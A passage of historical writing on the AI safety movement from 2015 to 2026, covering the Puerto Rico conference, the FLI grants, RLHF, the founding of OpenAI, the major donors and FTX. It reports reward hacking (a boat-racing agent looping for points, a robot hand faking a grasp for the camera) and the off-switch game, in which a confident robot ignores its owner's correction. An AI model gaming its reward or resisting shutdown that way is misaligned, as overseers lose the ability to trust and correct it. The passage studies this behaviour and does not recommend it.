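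Many AI researchers still thought the worry premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell replied that anyone planning to move humanity to Mars should consider what people would breathe there. Companies were already trying to build general AI, so Russell's reply is a good answer to someone who dismisses the whole subject. Ng's comparison is a stronger objection to detailed safety plans for machines that nobody yet knew how to design.

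### The conference

The physicist Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. In January 2015 it brought 79 people to San Juan for a conference on the future of AI. Tallinn alone paid for the conference, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, on the organising committee, along with Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together. Two other members, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had led a panel on the long-term future of AI for the main American association of AI researchers in 2008 and 2009. Some senior academics had taken up the subject well before Bostrom's book.

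The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing anyone's remarks without permission. Most of the programme covered jobs, law and how soon human-level AI might arrive. Only one session was about an intelligence explosion. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at it, and Legg, Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge joined the panel. Vinge and Yudkowsky had discussed the same subject with Robin Hanson on the Extropians' mailing list in 1998. Hanson also came to Puerto Rico, where the other guests included Google's general counsel.

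Job titles in conference records, including the Future of Life Institute's booklet of participants' biographies, *The Future of AI*, show that the two communities were about evenly represented. At least eleven participants worked at MIRI or Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and at least eleven at Google, which had bought DeepMind a year earlier. Two graduate students, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, belonged to both communities. Christiano studied theoretical computer science at Berkeley and wrote Rational Altruist, a blog about AI and philanthropy.

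### The open letter and Musk's donation

The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They said that AI might end disease and poverty and talked about avoiding "pitfalls", but did not mention extinction or superintelligence.

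More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had co-founded at Cambridge. By the end of the year, the letter had over 8,600 signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, all signed.

The mild wording made the letter easy to sign, so the signatures are poor evidence that researchers agreed with Bostrom. LeCun, for example, has repeatedly dismissed the fear that AI will take over. But a young computer scientist who wanted to work on safety could now point out that the leaders of her field had signed a letter calling it a proper subject for research.

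Musk drew a stronger conclusion than the text required. According to Revathi Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), he said that leading AI researchers were calling AI safety important, that he agreed, and that he would give $10 million for research.

### The first grants

About 300 applicants asked FLI for a total of $105 million. On 1 July 2015 it announced 37 winners. FLI's annual report gives the total awarded as $7.1 million, but the individual grants it lists add up to $6.7 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Musk had limited his share of this round to $6 million, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded.

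Sorting the grants by lead researcher and title gives this approximate breakdown:

| Type of work | Grants | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, mostly by university AI groups | 20 | $3.45 million | 51% |
| A centre for AI policy research, led by Bostrom | 1 | $1.50 million | 22% |
| Policy, economics, strategy and forecasting | 7 | $0.72 million | 11% |
| Technical research by people close to MIRI or effective altruism | 5 | $0.58 million | 9% |
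| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

MIRI's staff received $299,310, or 4.5% of the money. Benya Fallenstein got $250,000 of this for work on the agent foundations agenda, and Katja Grace got the rest for forecasting. Fallenstein's co-author Ramana Kumar, of Cambridge, received $36,750 for a related project on machines that reason about their own successors.

University researchers did much better, but only about five of their projects, with 12% of the money, were clearly about machine learning. Percy Liang of Stanford, for example, received $255,160 to study how to predict when a system will fail. Others worked on planning, game theory or proving that software is correct. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was under-represented and suspected that small budgets were part of the reason. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and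 some strong applicants withdrew. Many of the three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect to pay for one graduate student.

Even so, some of the academics were rethinking assumptions they shared with the rationalists. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University wanted AI systems to allow for dangers their designers had not imagined. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, his system would first rule out unsafe outcomes and then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Maximising expected utility from the start works only if the list of possible outcomes is good enough.

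Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) judged four of the projects especially likely to help the field grow and nine others promising. The foundation thought eight grants to people in the effective altruism community had paid for work they would probably have done anyway. It was also concerned that some academics might relabel their existing research as AI safety without changing it. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme by then, but that figure doesn't show how many came from relabelled research.

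The letter may have influenced public funding more than the grants did. Partly because of the letter, an official at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Russell. Russell then argued for including language like FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals.

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) calls the conference a "landmark event" and lists organisations that AI researchers founded in the following years, including Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Partnership on AI, an industry body, both from 2016. Belfield worked at CSER, so he was not a detached observer. His list begins with a group on fairness in machine learning from December 2014, a month before the conference. Researchers concerned about discrimination were organising for their own reasons, so not everything that followed the conference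 can be attributed to it.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei, Olah and Mané worked at Google and Schulman at OpenAI. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano also reviewed MIRI's mathematics for Open Philanthropy that year, so they knew the community's arguments well.

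They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the shortest route goes through it.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** It has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but not phones, although its owner has no time to check every item.
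- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

One possible remedy for side effects is a penalty for changing the surroundings. Suppose that cleaning earns the robot 10 points, the direct route earns 1 more for speed, and cleaning counts as 2 units of change and breaking the vase as 5. If each unit costs *k* points, the two routes are worth:

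Through the vase: 11 − 7k

Around the vase: 10 − 2k

The robot goes around the vase if *k* is above 0.2, but if *k* is above 5, it does best by not cleaning at all. Designers also have to define "change" carefully. If the robot loses points whenever anything in the room changes, it has a reason to stop people from moving the furniture.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace three of the five problems to older fears. They connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclips, reward hacking with Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. Amodei and his co-authors acknowledged the debate about superintelligence but thought researchers could discuss accidents more precisely without it. An engineer who found talk of extinction absurd, and who gave no weight to people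 in the distant future, could still want to prevent accidents such as a robot breaking a vase.

Researchers could also study these problems in existing systems. In December 2016 Jack Clark and Amodei described an OpenAI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

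The restatement had a drawback, because a solution to the small version of a problem may not solve the large one. An owner who finds a mess that a robot has covered up can retrain the robot, but people might not discover what a superintelligence had hidden in time. Researchers who worked only on the faults of existing systems could make steady progress without addressing the treacherous turn.

### Learning from human preferences

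FLI gave Christiano one of its smaller grants, $50,000. He wanted an AI to do what a human overseer would have done in its place, without the overseer having to make every decision. This would be safe only if the AI predicted the overseer correctly, and useful only if people could judge work too complex for them to do themselves.

In June 2017 Christiano published a related method with Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic, Legg and Amodei, in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Programmers usually train an agent by writing a formula for its reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for many of the things people want. The researchers had people compare behaviours instead:

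1. The agent tries various actions, at first almost at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people choose.
4. The agent practises to raise its score from the reward model, and the person then compares new clips.

If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of *a* and *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability:

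P(A preferred) = e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>)

A score of 3 against 2 gives a probability of 73%. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. On a set of standard simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward formula. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The method could also go wrong in a way Yudkowsky would have recognised. A simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball.

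OpenAI later applied the method to language. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to train models to summarise text, and Long Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of Ouyang's model to those of the original GPT-3, though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way that year, and other companies adopted similar methods. Stiennon had donated to FLI in 2015, and Ouyang had received $99,750 in FLI's first round of grants for research on software that works out what its users mean.

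The idea came only partly from the movement, since computer scientists had trained agents from human ratings and comparisons for years before 2017, though usually on simpler tasks. Christiano and his colleagues showed that the approach worked with deep neural networks and needed little enough human time to be practical. Christiano worked on it because of the alignment debate, which makes this the clearest case of a concern about superintelligence leading to a method the whole industry uses.

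### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Hassabis and Legg met at University College London and founded DeepMind with Suleyman in 2010 to build general AI, a goal few investors took seriously at the time. That August, Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's annual summit. Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, whose venture capital firm became one of DeepMind's first investors. Tallinn and Musk invested later. Legg shared some of the institute's fears and told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

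After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Musk worried that one company would control the most powerful AI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to him that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. Ilya Sutskever, who had attended the Puerto Rico conference as a Google researcher, became its research director. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Amodei, Olah and Brown all worked there before helping to found Anthropic.

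OpenAI's founders said they would share their research widely so that no single group could dominate. Scott Alexander objected within days, in a post called "Should AI Be Open?" He argued that sharing helps against a would-be dictator but not against an accident, because if a superintelligence is hard to control, publishing the means to build one lets the least careful group go first. A few weeks later, Sutskever told Musk in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He took the "open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit, even if OpenAI didn't share the science.

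### Whether the movement hastened the danger

People who feared superintelligence had thus helped to fund DeepMind and to found OpenAI, two companies that were trying to build it. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone to accelerate general AI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind to raise money and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reason to enjoy the irony of this, but he was well placed to know why OpenAI began.

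Critics can add that each attempt to stay ahead of a dangerous rival created another rival. DeepMind's sale to Google prompted Musk and Altman to start OpenAI, and ChatGPT's success then pushed Google to release products faster. Safety research contributed to that success, because training on human feedback turned an erratic text generator into an assistant that millions of people wanted to use.

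One reply is that others would have built these systems anyway. In 2012 Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network, and large companies began hiring deep-learning researchers before Bostrom's book came out. The three researchers' success owed nothing to LessWrong. The movement therefore probably did not change whether powerful AI would arrive, but it could have changed when it would arrive. Thiel's support mattered most in 2010, when DeepMind had few other sources of support.

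In 2023, Christiano defended his work on human feedback, arguing that the method had only a modest effect on the pace of progress because developers had other ways to make models useful. He added that holding it back might have left people unaware of what the models could do, leading to a more sudden jump later. He also considered it a necessary first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. His argument about pace is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without the method.

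"Astronomical Waste" implies that when superintelligence arrives matters little in itself, and that hastening it is harmful mainly if it leaves less time to make it safe. If the movement brought powerful AI two years closer but advanced safety research by five, it gained three years, but it lost three if those figures are reversed. Nobody has good estimates of either number. When FLI announced its grants, Tallinn had compared AI to a rocket, saying that the first task is to accelerate and that steering matters once the rocket picks up speed. His comparison leaves out the possibility that people working on safety also make AI more powerful, as Christiano and his colleagues did.

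## The large donors

A few people who made fortunes in technology have paid for most of the philanthropic work on AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna have given by far the most, though Jaan Tallinn has been giving for longer. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was also a large donor for a few months in 2022, until the exchange collapsed and it emerged that he had been spending his customers' money.

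Moskovitz and Tuna gave through Open Philanthropy. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and became independent in June 2017. Its staff investigated possible grants, and Good Ventures supplied nearly all the money. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, by which time it had started working with several major donors instead of mainly one. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving to all causes since 2014 at more than $4 billion.

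### How much they gave

In the table below, Coefficient Giving's figures come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical safety research, security, and recruiting and training new people. The 2024 figure for Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and most of the rest come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The shares are of the six funders' combined total.

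| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Share, 2025 | Share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168M | $351M | over $1B | 72% | 57% |
| Longview Philanthropy | under $30M | $60M | $350M | 12% | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | $250M | 0% | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | no figure | $30M | $100M | 6% | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13M | $35M | $30M | 7% | 2% |
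| Schmidt Sciences | no figure | $10M | $20M | 2% | 1% |

The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in 2022, by one estimate, and nothing afterwards. Smaller funds would add only a few percent to the totals.

These figures are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the 2026 estimate for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, assumes that it will move as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The definition of AI safety funding affects the figures even more. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counted only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, less than two-fifths of the foundation's own total. None of the figures include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

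Differences in definition cannot explain growth this large. In August 2026 alone Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient says it is moving quickly because its staff think AI could transform the world within a few years. They also expect other donors to arrive soon with a lot of money, which organisations can use well only if they have already had time to hire and plan.

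Some of that money will come from the success of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that most of this is paper wealth and reports doubts about the foundation's independence. Such a donor makes the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but it has a financial interest in one of the companies that safety researchers need to scrutinise.

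### Choosing AI as a cause

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, neglectedness is how little money and attention the problem already gets, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would bring. Effective altruists often write the three as factors whose units cancel:

good per extra dollar = (good / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

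Suppose two problems are equally important and tractable, but the world spends $10 million a year on one and $10 billion on the other. An extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 10% and on the second by 0.01%, so it does a thousand times as much good on the first. The formula favours causes that other donors ignore, and in 2015 AI safety was one of them.

It also implies that the advantage fades as spending grows. If tractability stays the same, an extra dollar does about a sixth as much good once spending has grown sixfold, which is roughly how much Coefficient's spending has grown since 2024. Donors can still justify giving more if they now think the problem is more important or more tractable than they did before. In an online discussion of climate charities, Moskovitz said that popular causes usually offer lower returns because, with so much attention on a problem, some of it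 is probably competent. But a cause may be neglected because the people who looked at it found nothing useful to do, as Karnofsky once suspected of AI risk.

Longtermist reasoning mainly affected how Open Philanthropy judged a cause's importance, because preventing extinction matters far more if future people count. Karnofsky did not want one set of estimates to decide all the funding, so in December 2016 he proposed "worldview diversification". This meant putting substantial money behind each of several plausible moral outlooks, even if one appeared to offer far more value. Open Philanthropy therefore kept funding malaria nets and campaigns against factory farming alongside AI safety.

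In 2021 the foundation made the division formal, with Karnofsky in charge of longtermist grants and Alexander Berger in charge of those for global health and well-being. It later renamed the longtermist half "Global Catastrophic Risks", a name that doesn't imply any view about future generations. Moskovitz, the largest donor in the field, wrote in 2023 that he thought they were underfunding existential risk "even without longtermism math", because FTX's money had gone and he expected powerful AI sooner. Scott Alexander had made the same case the year before, arguing that people alive today have enough reason to worry.

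### Stuart Russell's centre

Elon Musk's $10 million gift paid for the first sizeable round of safety grants in 2015, most of them small and short. Open Philanthropy wanted something more permanent, and in August 2016 it recommended $5,555,550 over five years to help Stuart Russell launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, an academic centre would help establish safety as a field of research and make it easier for other researchers to learn about the subject and work on it.

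Russell already had the academic standing that MIRI lacked, so students could work on alignment under him without leaving mainstream computer science. In "The Off-Switch Game", released late in 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues took up a problem close to MIRI's work on shutdown buttons. Imagine a robot considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 units or −10 to its owner. Acting at once is worth nothing on average. If the robot first lets her decide, and she knows which it is, she will allow the good action and switch the robot off before the bad one:

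0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason disappears once the robot is certain what its owner wants. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a confident robot would do better to ignore her. This argument is a mathematical version of Yudkowsky's 2001 idea that an AI unsure of its goals would accept correction, and it has the same weakness.

Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a grant of $11,955,246 over another five years for more research and student training.

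### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a much larger and stranger grant, of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. This came to $10 million a year, nine times the yearly funding it gave Russell's centre. If the whole sum is counted in 2017, it made up about 70% of the foundation's spending on AI risk that year.

OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy countered by proposing a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) states that the case for the grant "hinges on" the benefits of this partnership, though the foundation thought the money would probably do some good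 by itself.

Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, the organisation building it would have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two most likely to build it. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI widely, and listed Alexander's essay against openness among its sources, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It also admitted that it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

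The announcement ended by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation had also said that it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part" on its technical advisers' views. Some overlap was hard to avoid, because few people in 2017 knew both AI and the arguments about its risks. But two of the advisers worked for the organisation that received the money, so their advice was not independent, even though the foundation disclosed the connection.

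Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped found Anthropic, a rival company. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

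Critics on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have since called the grant a serious mistake. They argue that it funded faster progress, gave OpenAI a reputation for safety and encouraged people who cared about the risks to work there, and that the board could not control Altman when it tried. One critic calculated that the same money would have funded an organisation the size of MIRI in 2017 for about ten years.

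Moskovitz denies that the grant sped up AI. He puts the probability that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%", and thinks that if the grant had been refused, OpenAI would most likely have looked for investors sooner and moved to a for-profit structure before 2019, when it actually did so. He hopes the grant slowed things down slightly. A commenter replied that research is like drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough, more money means more chances. OpenAI has since said that it raised about $135 million in donations as a non-profit. On this model, the last $30 million would raise the chance of at least one breakthrough from 65% to 74%. Moskovitz thought the analogy was wrong because, in his experience, investors would fund a strong laboratory on its story and its smaller successes, so OpenAI could have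 replaced the money.

It is harder to judge whether the board seat was worth having. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda, but that some of what happened may be legally confidential and that it is difficult to show what any one director changed. Defenders of the grant can point out that the board did use its power in 2023, and that many observers at first expected the dismissal to last. If it had, the same critics might think the $30 million well spent. But if staff and investors could reverse the board's most important decision within a week, the seat carried much less power than Open Philanthropy had hoped. Karnofsky has accepted that, other things being equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but argues that OpenAI also set some good precedents.

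### How Jaan Tallinn's fund divides its money

Tallinn began the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. For each round, it recruits outside "recommenders" to assess the applications, rather than relying on a permanent staff. The recommenders use software called the S-process, short for "simulation process", to turn their opinions into grant amounts.

Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant showing how valuable the next dollar would be. The curves usually slope downwards, because a group's first $100,000 matters more than its fifth. Suppose a recommender thinks the first dollar to group A is worth 10 units, with the value of each further dollar falling steadily to zero at $500,000. She thinks the first dollar to group B is worth 6 units, with the value falling steadily to zero at $300,000. If she has $400,000 to give, she does best by giving A $300,000 and B $100,000. The next dollar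 is then worth 4 units to either group, so she gains nothing by moving money between them. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much he wants to defer to each. The software simulates many ways of delegating the money, the recommenders argue and revise their curves, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve recommenders, with six on the main track, three on the fairness track and three on the freedom track. The recommenders included Nate Soares of MIRI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Irene Solaiman, who works on AI policy. Recommendations totalled $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million the fund had forecast. The freedom track alone accounted for $13.99 million, against a forecast of $2–4 million.

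An applicant in this system needs a few enthusiasts more than it needs general approval. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from biology and the social sciences into AI safety, received $1,014,000, of which the main track contributed only $12,000. At Open Philanthropy, a proposal that most of the relevant staff thought weak would probably have failed. The S-process is therefore more open to unusual work, but also to work that most informed people have good reasons to reject. Recommenders also have little time. One recommender in an earlier round, which distributed $9.6 million, thought he had spent too few hours for the sums involved.

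The fund also tries to attract other donors. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if a group raises money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends more grants than he was willing to fund. But the recommenders are still dividing Tallinn's money, and he decides whose judgement to rely on. His published priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches.

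### The FTX Future Fund

MacAskill had met Bankman-Fried, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and encouraged him to earn as much as he could and give it away. Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and was soon worth more than $20 billion on paper. In February 2022 he and his colleagues launched the Future Fund to support longtermist projects. Nick Beckstead, who had answered Karnofsky's doubts about existential risk in 2010, left Open Philanthropy to run it, and MacAskill was an adviser. They hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion.

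The fund gave more than a hundred people budgets to award grants on its behalf and accepted about 4% of open applications. By the end of June it had made about 260 grants and investments worth $132 million, roughly $20 million of it for AI safety. Ought received $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine received $1.5 million for alignment theory. The fund also paid smaller sums for a course in machine learning safety and a new survey of AI researchers' expectations, and offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. By August, after about six months, its AI grants came to perhaps $32 million, compared with the estimated $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in all of 2023.

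In early November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and it could not pay them. About $8 billion was missing, much of it lent to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Beckstead, MacAskill and the rest of the Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

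Within a week the field went from two very large donors to one. Grantees lost money they had been promised, and some had already hired staff or left jobs in expectation of it. Those who had been paid were also at risk, because American bankruptcy law lets administrators try to recover certain payments, especially those made in the ninety days before a filing. These groups had to decide whether to spend the money, keep it in reserve or give it back. Christiano's Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to repay about $27 million. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply to it, but paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how selective it now had to be.

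### Double or nothing

On his podcast in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would take an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the second Earth would not have existed anyway. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, and he said he would.

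Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the figures are:

Expected value: 1.02<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.22

Chance that anything survives: 0.51<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.0012

The expected value is up by 22%, but the chance that anyone survives is only about 0.1% (one in 840). The whole average comes from that one case, in which there are 1,024 Earths. If the game goes on, the expected value grows without limit while the chance of survival approaches zero.

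A longtermist who simply adds up expected value has to accept Cowen's bet, because the prize is a second world with a long future of its own. Bostrom's main conclusion was that avoiding extinction comes before nearly everything else, but he was comparing extinction with delay, not with the chance of a second world. Longtermists who refuse the bet therefore need a further principle.

The easiest objection to the bet is that value does not grow in proportion to quantity. With a 51% chance of winning, the first bet is worth taking only if the second Earth is worth at least 96% as much as the first, because 0.51 × 1.96 is almost exactly 1. This makes the bet much easier to refuse than Beckstead and Teruji Thomas's series of swaps, where each swap slightly lowers the chance of winning in exchange for a far larger payoff.

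Bankman-Fried argued on Twitter in 2020 that altruists should take bigger risks than ordinary investors, because the world's problems are so large that a donor's second billion does nearly as much good as the first. This is plausible for a small donor to a large cause, but he was one of the two or three largest donors to AI safety. His second billion would have gone to weaker projects, while losing the first would have forced good ones to close. Under the Kelly criterion, the usual rule for maximising the long-run growth of a fortune, someone offered an even-money bet with a 51% chance of winning should stake 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%, of what she has. Staking so little means she gains very little on each bet but never goes bankrupt.

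Other longtermists object to maximising itself. Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky published an essay arguing that maximisation is "perilous" because people who push one measure of the good to its limit are relying on having measured the right thing. He thought effective altruism worked reasonably well mainly because most of its members didn't take its central idea to extremes. MacAskill responded to the fraud by quoting passages from his own book and earlier essays that argued against violating people's rights for the greater good. He regards moral uncertainty as a reason to respect those rights, since an act that looks best under one moral theory may be gravely wrong under another.

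These replies show that a longtermist can consistently refuse the bet, but only by adding limits that longtermism itself doesn't supply. Bankman-Fried had mostly declined to add them. At his trial, Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he talked about being willing to flip a coin if tails would destroy the world, as long as heads would make it more than twice as good. This is some evidence that he applied the idea to his business. The idea can't excuse what he did, even on his own terms, because he bet other people's money without telling them the odds.

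### Whether concentrated money narrowed the research

If one foundation supplies about 70% of the money, a researcher it turns down has few other places to go. Researchers may then choose topics they expect its staff to like, and nobody would see the projects they never proposed. A commenter replying to lukeprog in *lukeprog's Quick takes* explained that Good Ventures used to approve almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended, so outsiders could easily infer that a group without funding had probably failed to convince the staff. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including research on "digital minds" (AI systems that might have experiences of moral importance). After that, a group might go without money because the donors objected, even if the staff admired its work.

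Moskovitz has said that he believed work on digital minds was valuable in expectation, but thought it would make people think that the fear of AI was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. An AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways, and he thought the confusion would harm the whole movement's reputation as well as him. This is a reasonable concern for a donor whose name is attached to everything he funds, but it also clearly shows one person's view of public relations affecting which questions get studied. He has said that he would like more donors to share both burdens.

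The main reply is that hardly anyone else offered funding. In 2023 and 2024 the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on AI safety, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser (username lukeprog), who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, wrote that millions of dollars were available for one kind of AI policy work, but that years of searching had turned up only a few proposals good enough to fund. Other evidence also suggests money was not the main obstacle. In 2023 a training programme now called MATS had 460 applicants for about 60 places and cost under $1 million to run. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* concludes that the main obstacle was probably a shortage of experienced people to supervise newcomers.

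Muehlhauser's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people who judged the proposals were also the ones accused of having narrow tastes. A better test is what happens to a subject when its largest funder loses interest. Work on digital minds survived, since Longview now has a fund for it and Macroscopic pays for work on AI welfare. Mathematical work in MIRI's tradition has survived on a smaller scale. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended just under $1 million in total for a network of agent foundations researchers, a programme led by the former MIRI mathematician Sam Eisenstat, and a laboratory that studies the theory of rational agents. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution was more than 160 times that total.

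Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded work beyond what it already believed in. It supported MIRI for years despite its advisers' doubts, and in 2026 it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, just twelve days after a first conversation. But a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Approval is now much faster, but applicants it refuses must still turn to other funders, who together had less than half as much to give in 2025.

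## Anthropic and the political dispute of 2026

Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of the largest donors to AI safety, were also early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Its seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic the following year. Critics describe the company as a product of effective altruism, but its leaders say they do not belong to the movement. The disagreement became a national political argument in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction and allies of President Trump blamed effective altruists for the alarm.

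### The founders' ties

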